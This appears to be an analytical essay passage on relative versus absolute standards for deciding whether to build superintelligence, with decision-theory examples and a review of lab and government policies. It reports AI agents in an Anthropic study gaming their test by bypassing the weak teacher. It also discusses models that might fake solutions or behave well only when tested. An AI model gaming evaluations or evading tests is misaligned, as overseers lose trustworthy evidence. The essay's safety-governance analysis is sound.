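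In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), Dai lists many other problems he has tried to explain, including the danger that power granted by AI would corrupt people's values. He doubts that anyone could make them all legible to the relevant people. He suggests it might be more effective to convince leaders that there are probably important problems they can't see, and that it is very risky to base decisions only on the ones they can. This would also help if safe superintelligence is infeasible, because a board would only have to know that reviewers can run out of objections to an unsafe method, without understanding why every method might fail.

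### A relative score in the news

A recent experiment shows what can happen to a relative result when other people report it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes a study, earlier than the one by Chen and colleagues, in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weak one.

The measure of success was the "performance gap recovered". A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would if trained on correct answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would be right 80% of the time with that training. A score of 0.97 then means the strong model is right 79.4% of the time and still wrong about one time in five.

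Two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days. The nine AI agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on code, and it made no statistically significant difference when Anthropic tried it on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4. Some agents also gamed the test. On mathematics problems, for example, one found that the most common answer was usually right and had the strong model choose it, bypassing the teacher.

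On the day Anthropic published the study, *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) summarised the result as a "97% success rate on AI safety benchmark". The article later mentions the performance gap, but the summary leaves out the comparison with the best achievable result, so someone who read only the summary would probably think that the AI had passed 97% of a safety test.

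This doesn't always happen. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* explains the scale correctly and reports in its headline that the gains vanished in production. Neither article claims that the result would make a superintelligence safe, so the episode shows only the first part of how a claim gets from a paper to a boardroom.

The experiment also did not address the question of feasibility. The researchers had the correct answers, so they knew the best achievable performance. With a superintelligence, people might have no correct answers to compare with, and then they couldn't calculate the score.

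### How laboratories define success

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team and now leads alignment science at Anthropic, has proposed the closest thing to a relative standard in a laboratory's recent plans. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he writes that researchers don't have to align superintelligence directly, but they do need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves. He argues that if people could work out how to align a superintelligence, an automated researcher of human ability could too.

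The argument has the same form as the claim about method M. Suppose people could find a safe method in 70 worlds out of 100. Leike's automated researcher would find one in those 70, perhaps much faster than people. The outcome in the other 30 depends on whether it reports failure or produces something that only looks like a solution. One reader of the post worried about such false solutions. Human scientists catch each other's mistakes partly because they make different ones, but many copies of one model may all make the same subtle error, with nobody independent to notice.

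Leike thinks alignment increasingly looks solvable, but he doesn't infer that superintelligence will be safe. He warns that the problem isn't solved yet and that rapid progress may leave little time to finish the work. His evidence of progress comes mostly from automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the results. He calls these audits very imperfect, and he describes current work as alignment "on easy mode" because people could still read and understand what models did.

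Evan Hubinger, who works at the same company, has a more demanding idea of success. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he writes that developers will eventually need to be confident in advance that a training process won't produce a misaligned model, even if they can't fully understand what the process is doing or reliably check the outcome. He thought most models of the time were fairly well aligned, but that this was weak evidence about the hard cases. In early 2024, he had estimated a 20–25% chance of a catastrophic problem from training on long-term, real-world tasks, the highest of the three dangers he considered. Almost two years later, he thought developers had barely encountered this danger because they had done so little training of that kind.

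Hubinger also wants researchers to build small, deliberately misaligned models to study, partly because these can provide evidence that the hard problems are real and so persuade others to invest in solving them. In Dai's terms, this work makes the problems more legible.

According to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, OpenAI's leaders wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future, and that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond control. Their statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), proposes that developers demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before passing each new capability threshold. However, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the first threshold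 or the evidence needed to pass its monitoring check. In a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the statement a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

That seems too harsh, but a lot depends on what "sufficient" means. The standard is absolute if it means that the remaining risk is low enough, but it becomes relative if developers come to treat safeguards as sufficient whenever nobody knows of better ones. The same could happen to safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. A reviewer who accepts a safety case because it is the most rigorous anyone can make has applied a relative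 standard, perhaps without noticing.

| Source | What would count as success | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | A weakly supervised model does as well as it could with correct answers | The best that model could do |
| Chen and colleagues, August 2026 | A known failure disappears from the tests | A perfect score |
| Leike | An AI does alignment research as well as people and is more trustworthy | Human researchers |
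| Hubinger | Developers are confident before training that the model will be aligned | Safety itself |
| Alignment Research Center | The estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably low | A chosen level of risk |
| OpenAI | Developers show that their safeguards are sufficient | Not yet specified |

Some researchers have become much less worried for reasons other than a relative result. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Garriga-Alonso points to models that learn human values from text, and to gradual progress that lets developers learn from failures.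 These are reasons to think that current methods will work, so both men may be too optimistic without having overlooked a condition attached to a relative result.

Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. It describes models as becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. For now, people seem to declare success prematurely more often by extrapolating from well-behaved current models to superintelligence than by applying a relative standard.

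### What would a clear case look like?

No laboratory or research programme seems to have clearly and publicly inferred from a purely relative result that a system is safe. This is only weak evidence that the risk of such a mistake is small. Nobody has yet shown that a method would be safe whenever any method would be, so there has been no such result to misreport. And if an adviser briefing a chief executive left out the condition that a safe method exists, outsiders would probably never see the briefing.

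A clear case would need a chain of documents. The first would state a result with its condition, such as "this training method is safe if any is". A later one would rely on that result but leave out the condition, and the people deciding to train or release a system would cite the later document as evidence of safety. It would also have to be likely that they would have chosen differently if that document had included the condition, because otherwise they might have accepted the risk anyway.

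Safety cases are a good place to look for this problem, because developers have to write down why they think a system is safe enough. An early sign would be a developer arguing mainly that no other method would do better, without estimating how likely the best method is to fail.

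## What should decision makers infer from a method that meets the standard?

If somebody has to build a superintelligence, a method that meets the relative standard is usually the one to use, because no other available method has a better chance of being safe. But meeting the standard does not change q, the probability that our world is feasible. A board deciding whether to build therefore needs a separate argument that some available method works in our world, and the people who compared the methods may not have one.

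The qualifier "usually" is needed because some developers also care how badly a method fails. In the earlier regret example, method A met the standard but lost 100 when it failed. The more cautious method C lost 40 in a feasible world and 70 in an infeasible one. Between these two, A has the lower expected loss only when q is above about 0.43. A developer who must build one of them, and who thinks the probability that safe superintelligence is feasible is lower than that, should choose C.

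### When is building better than holding back?

The invented losses in that example were 0 for a safe superintelligence, 10 for going without one and 100 for a catastrophe. A method that meets the standard fails with probability 1 − q, so building with it has an expected loss of 100 × (1 − q). This is lower than the loss of 10 from not building only if q is above 0.9. At q = 0.7, the expected loss from building is 30.

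More generally, if going without superintelligence loses N and a catastrophe loses C, building is better only if q exceeds 1 − N/C.

| Loss from going without superintelligence | Loss from a catastrophe | Build only if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 97 | 100 | 0.03 |

Nobody knows the right losses to assign to each outcome, but a board that votes to build has implicitly chosen some. If its members think q is 0.7, they are treating a world without superintelligence as at least 30% as bad as a catastrophe, and they should be willing to say so.

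A method that falls slightly short of the standard needs a higher q. If it is safe in 95% of feasible worlds, q must be about 0.95 for the overall chance of safety to reach 0.9.

A board should use the rule even when experts disagree. If half of the experts it trusts put q at 0.99 and the other half put it at 0.5, the average is about 0.75. The expected loss depends on that average, so the board should hold back even though half of its experts are almost certain that the method will work.

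### What if a rival would build anyway?

Holding back looks much worse if someone else will then build carelessly. Let h be the chance that a rival builds if this developer doesn't, and suppose that the rival's method always fails. Not building now loses 100 with probability h and 10 otherwise, for an expected loss of 10 + 90h. At q = 0.7, building still has an expected loss of 30, so it becomes the better choice once h exceeds 20/90, or about 0.22. For any value of h, building is better only if q exceeds 0.9 × (1 − h).

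| Chance that a rival builds (h) | Expected loss from holding back | Build only if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 28 | 0.72 |
| 0.4 | 46 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 82 | 0.18 |

A developer who is 80% sure that a rival will build superintelligence could therefore justify a method with only a 20% chance of working. This result comes almost entirely from the assumption about the rival, which has two parts that are easy to miss.

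First, the calculation assumes that building a safe superintelligence prevents the rival's catastrophe. If it doesn't, and the rival is just as likely to build either way, then at q = 0.7 and h = 0.5 building loses 65 on average and holding back loses 55. The value of h no longer affects the comparison, and the rule goes back to q > 0.9, because the risk from the rival is the same either way and so gives the developer no reason to take an additional risk.

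Second, the calculation assumes that the rival can't or won't use the better method. If the developer gave the method away and the rival used it, holding back would lose only 20 at q = 0.7 and h = 0.5. The rule is again q > 0.9, whatever the value of h, unless the rival is certain to build. So a developer who has a method that meets the standard and worries about careless rivals has a strong reason to publish it before considering whether to build. Publication might do harm by encouraging more companies to build, but even if it raised h from 0.3 to 0.6, the loss from holding back would fall from 37 to 22.

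Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, relies on something like the first part in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He writes that the strongest argument he sees for quickly training much smarter models is the need to defend against other AI, for example by securing computer systems and stopping rogue agents. He adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. This kind of defence needs an aligned AI, so it doesn't help if every method fails. It also doesn't obviously need superintelligence, since today's models can already find and fix security flaws.

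### What an agreement would change

The value of h depends on what other developers expect. Suppose two companies each put their own method's chance of success at 0.7 and believe that the other's always fails. Each should build only if it thinks the other is more than 22% likely to build. Both will hold back and lose 10 if they expect restraint, but if they expect a race, both will build and each will see the other's behaviour as proof that it was right.

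A verifiable agreement might move decision makers from the second situation to the first. If it lowered h from 0.4 to 0.1, the expected loss from holding back would fall from 46 to 19, below the 30 from building. Holding back would then be the better decision, even though nobody had learned anything new about alignment.

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders seemed to think that h was close to 1. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work, "So we have to get it right". That conclusion is natural if somebody is bound to build superintelligence, but getting it right is possible only in a feasible world.

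The company's position has since changed. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman told staff that September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. In November he and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on superintelligence, arguing that rules have to apply to everyone so that cautious developers don't fall behind. They said that OpenAI's own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). That pause lasted less than two weeks, so it is weak evidence about whether companies could hold back for years.

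The philosopher Toby Ord is more optimistic than OpenAI's leaders were in 2023. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview from July 2026, he argues that a ban on superintelligence and a treaty between the United States and China are both possible. People who discussed an older forum post, *What would we do if alignment were futile?*, were much more pessimistic. One thought governments wouldn't coordinate even if godlike aliens ordered them to. Another expected that only a highly visible disaster, on the scale of the September 11 attacks, would get them to act. A third warned that export controls might backfire by convincing competitors that powerful AI was within reach.

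Alignment researchers have no special expertise on this question, so a board that uses the rival argument should ask somebody else, preferably from outside the company, to estimate h and explain what would lower it.

### What to ask the researchers

People who see the relative standard as a research filter should want different things from a team presenting a method than people who think the standard hides danger.

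On the first view, the team has done its job if it can produce the list of failures it excused. Each entry would describe a case in which every method seems to fail, how likely the case is, and which requirements it depends on. Suppose a list has three entries with probabilities of 10%, 8% and 5%. The chance that at least one is true is then between 10% and 23%, depending on how much they overlap. So q is at most 0.9, before any allowance for cases nobody has thought of. With the losses above and no rival, that is enough to rule out building, and the board could work this out without understanding the technical details.

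On the second view, the developer should have to produce evidence that our world is feasible before it builds. Asking for the list isn't enough, because teams tend to list what they can describe and a board may treat a short list as reassurance. Good scores on tests that a dangerous system could also pass aren't enough either. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, told the podcast host Tom Reed in June 2026 that the leading companies' plans for controlling superintelligence might work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. On this view, the lack of such an argument would be a reason not to build yet.

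The two views differ in practice when nobody can estimate q. Someone who holds the first might use a best guess and continue, while someone who holds the second would treat the missing estimate as a "no". The second policy seems better for the decision to build, since a mistaken delay is usually easier to correct than a catastrophe.

### Is it worth waiting?

Waiting can help because researchers might find a safe method, or might learn that nothing works and persuade people not to build superintelligence. Suppose that current methods fail in 30 worlds out of 100. In 15 of these, another ten years of research would produce a safe method, and in the other 15 no safe method is possible. Suppose also that getting a safe superintelligence ten years late loses 2.

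| Plan | Safe superintelligence | Catastrophe | No superintelligence | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 70 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Wait ten years, then build regardless | 85 | 15 | 0 | 16.7 |
| Wait ten years, then build unless research has shown that nothing works | 85 | 5 | 10 | 7.7 |

The last plan assumes that research would reveal the truth in 10 of the 15 hopeless worlds. That discovery makes waiting better than never building. Without it, waiting would still end in catastrophe in all 15 hopeless worlds, ten years later. Those extra years would be worth something to the people who lived through them, which the table doesn't include, but they wouldn't lead to a safe system.

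Waiting also gives rivals more time to build superintelligence. If there is a 3% chance each year that a careless rival builds it, the chance over ten years is about 26%, and the expected loss from the last plan rises from 7.7 to about 32. Waiting is then slightly worse than building now, if building now would have prevented the rival's catastrophe. At 1% a year, the expected loss is about 17. An agreement between developers may therefore be worth more than any particular research project, because it would provide the time that research needs.

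Money might replace some of that time. *What would we do if alignment were futile?*, which its author no longer endorses, guesses that the world spent $100 million a year on alignment research and that progress grew with the square root of spending. On those assumptions, spending $2 billion a year would produce 22 years' worth of progress in five years. This would help if a method exists but hasn't been found yet.

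### Bostrom on the best time to launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches very different conclusions about waiting, mainly because he assigns different losses. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who are alive today. Without superintelligence, he assumes, they have about 40 years left on average. With a safe one, medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching immediately then increases life expectancy if

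(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97%. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette.

This applies the same rule to different numbers. Going without superintelligence loses 1,360 of the 1,400 years and a catastrophe loses all of them, so q only has to exceed 0.03. If superintelligence added just 20 years to people's lives, q would have to exceed about 0.67. A company with q at 0.7 could therefore justify building superintelligence under either set of figures. It should hold back under the losses of 10 and 100, but only because those figures make different assumptions about what people stand to lose, not about alignment.

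Two objections to the 97% figure seem strong. The first is that the calculation gives no weight to future generations. Anyone who cares about them will think extinction is far worse than 40 lost years for everyone alive, and will need q to be much closer to 1. Bostrom doesn't deny this. In a note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to analyse which timing would minimise existential risk, but left that for later work that he might never do.

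Average life expectancy also doesn't show how the years are shared. Suppose a launch has a 97% chance of killing everyone and otherwise lets everyone live for 1,400 years. It has the same average as a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and let the rest live for 1,400 years. Most people would surely refuse the second launch, and it isn't clear why they should accept the first.

Bostrom then assumes that the risk falls as safety research advances. If research is very fast, a short wait is enough. If it is very slow, waiting reduces the risk so little that he would launch early, while more of the people alive today can still benefit. He would wait longest when progress is between these extremes, slow but still worth waiting for. But if the initial risk is extremely high and research barely reduces it, he thinks nobody should ever launch.

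So in his model, restraint is not necessarily the best choice even if no method will ever be found. Suppose the risk is 30% and will stay there because no method will ever work in the remaining 30 worlds out of 100. By his figures, launching gives an average of 980 years and never launching gives 40, so he would launch at once. Under the rule with losses of 10 and 100, the same facts favor not launching.

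He expects waiting to be most useful once developers have a system that is ready to launch, because researchers can then study that system instead of its weaker predecessors. He assumes they would progress very rapidly for a few weeks or months and fairly fast for about a year, after which further gains would slowly shrink. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for months or a few years when the system is ready. He also warns that badly designed pauses could do more harm than good. Yudkowsky's concern about the first critical try applies here, since the pause only works if people can study such a system without letting it escape.

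In the version closest to the question of feasibility, developers don't know how dangerous their system is. The risk could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely, for an average of 50%. They test the system repeatedly, and a system with a 20% risk fails a test 20% of the time. Bostrom finds that they should launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. He notes that this approach is valuable only if decision makers are willing to let the results change what they do.

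The tests in this model may be more trustworthy than real ones. Passing one test would lower the average risk from 50% to about 20%, leaving aside any safety work in between. But if a dangerous system could recognise tests and behave well in them, it would pass as often as a safe one, and the average risk would stay at 50% however many tests the system passed.

### Could an atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

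The builders of the first atomic bomb also had to decide whether a test could cause a disaster before they ran one. In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of physicists in Berkeley to work out how a bomb might function. One, Edward Teller, raised the possibility that the heat of an explosion would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. This fusion would release more heat and fuse more nitrogen, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe, another member, checked the idea and concluded that it was extremely unlikely.

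Arthur Compton, who ran that part of the project, recalls in his memoir *Atomic Quest* (1956) that he decided nobody must ever make an atomic bomb unless the physicists reached a firm and reliable conclusion that it couldn't explode the air or the sea. He thought it would be better to live under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a Los Alamos report from 1946, a year after the first test. For the reaction to spread, burning nitrogen would have to produce energy faster than the hot air radiated it away. They made assumptions that favoured ignition and still found that energy losses would exceed gains at any temperature. Even so, they thought further work was highly desirable, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

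Compton's requirement was absolute. A relative requirement would have been only that the proposed bomb be as safe as any other bomb of its power. The designers could have met that easily, because if one such bomb would ignite the air, the others probably would too. Compton still would not have known whether the proposed bomb would ignite the air.

Compton may also have had a numerical risk limit in mind. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him for an article in 1959, reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Bethe later denied that there had ever been a real chance of disaster. If Buck's figure is right, Compton's limit was more than 30,000 times stricter than the 10% risk that the invented losses allow.

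The physicists agreed on which quantities to compare, and could replace the ones they didn't know with pessimistic guesses. Nobody has an equivalent comparison for superintelligence. The physicists' calculation also supported going ahead, so we don't know what Compton, or the generals above him, would have done with the opposite answer.

### A prize for proving alignment impossible

The forum post *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite* considers that missing case, in which the physicists proved that the first bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Countries might then have secured the world's uranium, watched for enrichment plants and punished anyone who built one. Humanity's position would have been frightening, but it would have had a chance. Without the calculation, the first test would have killed everyone.

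The writer therefore proposes an "Impossibility X-Prize" of perhaps $10 million for a proof that alignment is impossible. If no proof exists, nobody is paid, and the search for one might still suggest new methods or rule out bad ones. A commenter suggested that a proof in either direction should win, as with traditional mathematics prizes, and the writer agreed. Another participant thought this change would also make the prize less politically divisive.

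The proposal is less clear about what the winner would have to prove. When questioned, the writer explained that the proof would have to show that nobody could ever guarantee control of AI as it became more intelligent. Such a proof, like the existing impossibility results, might not change q at all. One critic replied that a theorem would have to show that there is no case in which anyone can prove safety, and knew of no such result. The critic also doubted that a lack of mathematical certainty would stop a developer who was "99.9% certain".

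People also disagreed about whether a proof would change anyone's conduct. The writer imagined a senator confronting a chief executive with proof that no one could guarantee human control, and an expert telling China's leader that the Communist Party would eventually lose power to machines. One commenter agreed that a rigorous, authoritative proof would help against people who dismiss the danger as science fiction. A sceptic replied that the executive would just say the proof's assumptions didn't apply to the company's system. The sceptic thought an unsolved problem was already enough reason not to build, and that developers who ignored it would probably ignore a proof too. Others thought a proof might cover only one type of AI and leave developers free to try another, as if physicists had ruled out atomic bombs but not hydrogen bombs.

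The sceptic is right that the building rule doesn't need a proof. With losses of 10 and 100 and no rival, anyone who thinks q is below 0.9 should already hold back, so proving that q is 0 wouldn't change their decision. But a proof could affect h. Two companies that privately think q is 0.7 may both build because each doubts that the other will hold back. If each knew that the other had seen a convincing proof that every method fails, both could expect the other to hold back, provided that neither was reckless enough to build anyway.

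That effect depends on how easily outsiders can check the argument. *What would we do if alignment were futile?* makes this point about Yudkowsky's pessimism, which at the time hadn't convinced even many alignment researchers. It seeks an answer to whether he was right that intelligent people outside the field could verify. A short proof from assumptions that everyone accepts would be easiest to check. A long argument from disputed assumptions is much more likely, and would probably change fewer minds than a visible accident.

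### Which test do current laws and company rules apply?

Several recent statements and rules set conditions for building very powerful AI. One way to compare them is to check whether a method M that meets the relative standard when q is 0.7 would satisfy each set of conditions.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", along with strong public support. This test is absolute, because a consensus that M was the best method in existence wouldn't satisfy it. Scientists would also have to agree that M would work. The statement doesn't specify how confident they would have to be or who would decide whether they agreed.

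Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and it has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Such a ban goes further than an absolute standard because it would apply to M even if q were 1. In the building rule, it is a way to lower h, at least within the United States. We would lose the most from the ban if a safe method exists.

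OpenAI's rules are harder to classify. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. That November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company handles a model from training to release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that a model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. The company concedes that it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, so during research it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring.

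A rule that can require stopping is absolute in form, because it doesn't approve a model merely for being the safest available. But the result depends on how much evidence counts as enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main policy on severe risks, forbids releasing a highly capable model until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". Like "sufficient safeguards" in OpenAI's later proposal, that phrase could set a relative or an absolute standard. M would minimise the risk at q = 0.7, but a 30% chance of catastrophe surely isn't sufficiently small. An internal group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision. The wording also matters outside OpenAI because, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observe in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, new laws increasingly rely on documents like this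 one to hold companies to account.

The shared limits that Altman and Brockman proposed on November 30 would apply to every developer. Constantin reports that they want to measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and to base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. That condition would be absolute, because the limit would apply to a model nobody could monitor even if every other model were worse. But being able to monitor a model isn't quite the same as the model being safe. The proposal also doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Pachocki had earlier suggested that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce safety requirements that developers must meet before continuing.

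The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. These commitments concern procedure, so they include no test of safety, relative or absolute. An auditor could confirm that a company followed its own controls without anyone asking whether those controls would work on a superintelligence.

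| Instrument | Kind of test | Would M pass at q = 0.7? |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Absolute | No, because scientists wouldn't agree that it is safe |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Prohibition | No, and it would fail even at q = 1 |
| OpenAI's safety reviews | Absolute in form | Probably not, but the company decides what evidence is enough |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Unclear | Yes if "minimized" decides it, no if "sufficiently" does |
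| OpenAI's proposed shared limits | Absolute, but about monitoring | Only if people could still monitor the system |
| White House accord | Procedural | Possibly, if the company had followed its own controls |

None of these rules requires anyone to estimate q. The accord might later require something similar, since minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.
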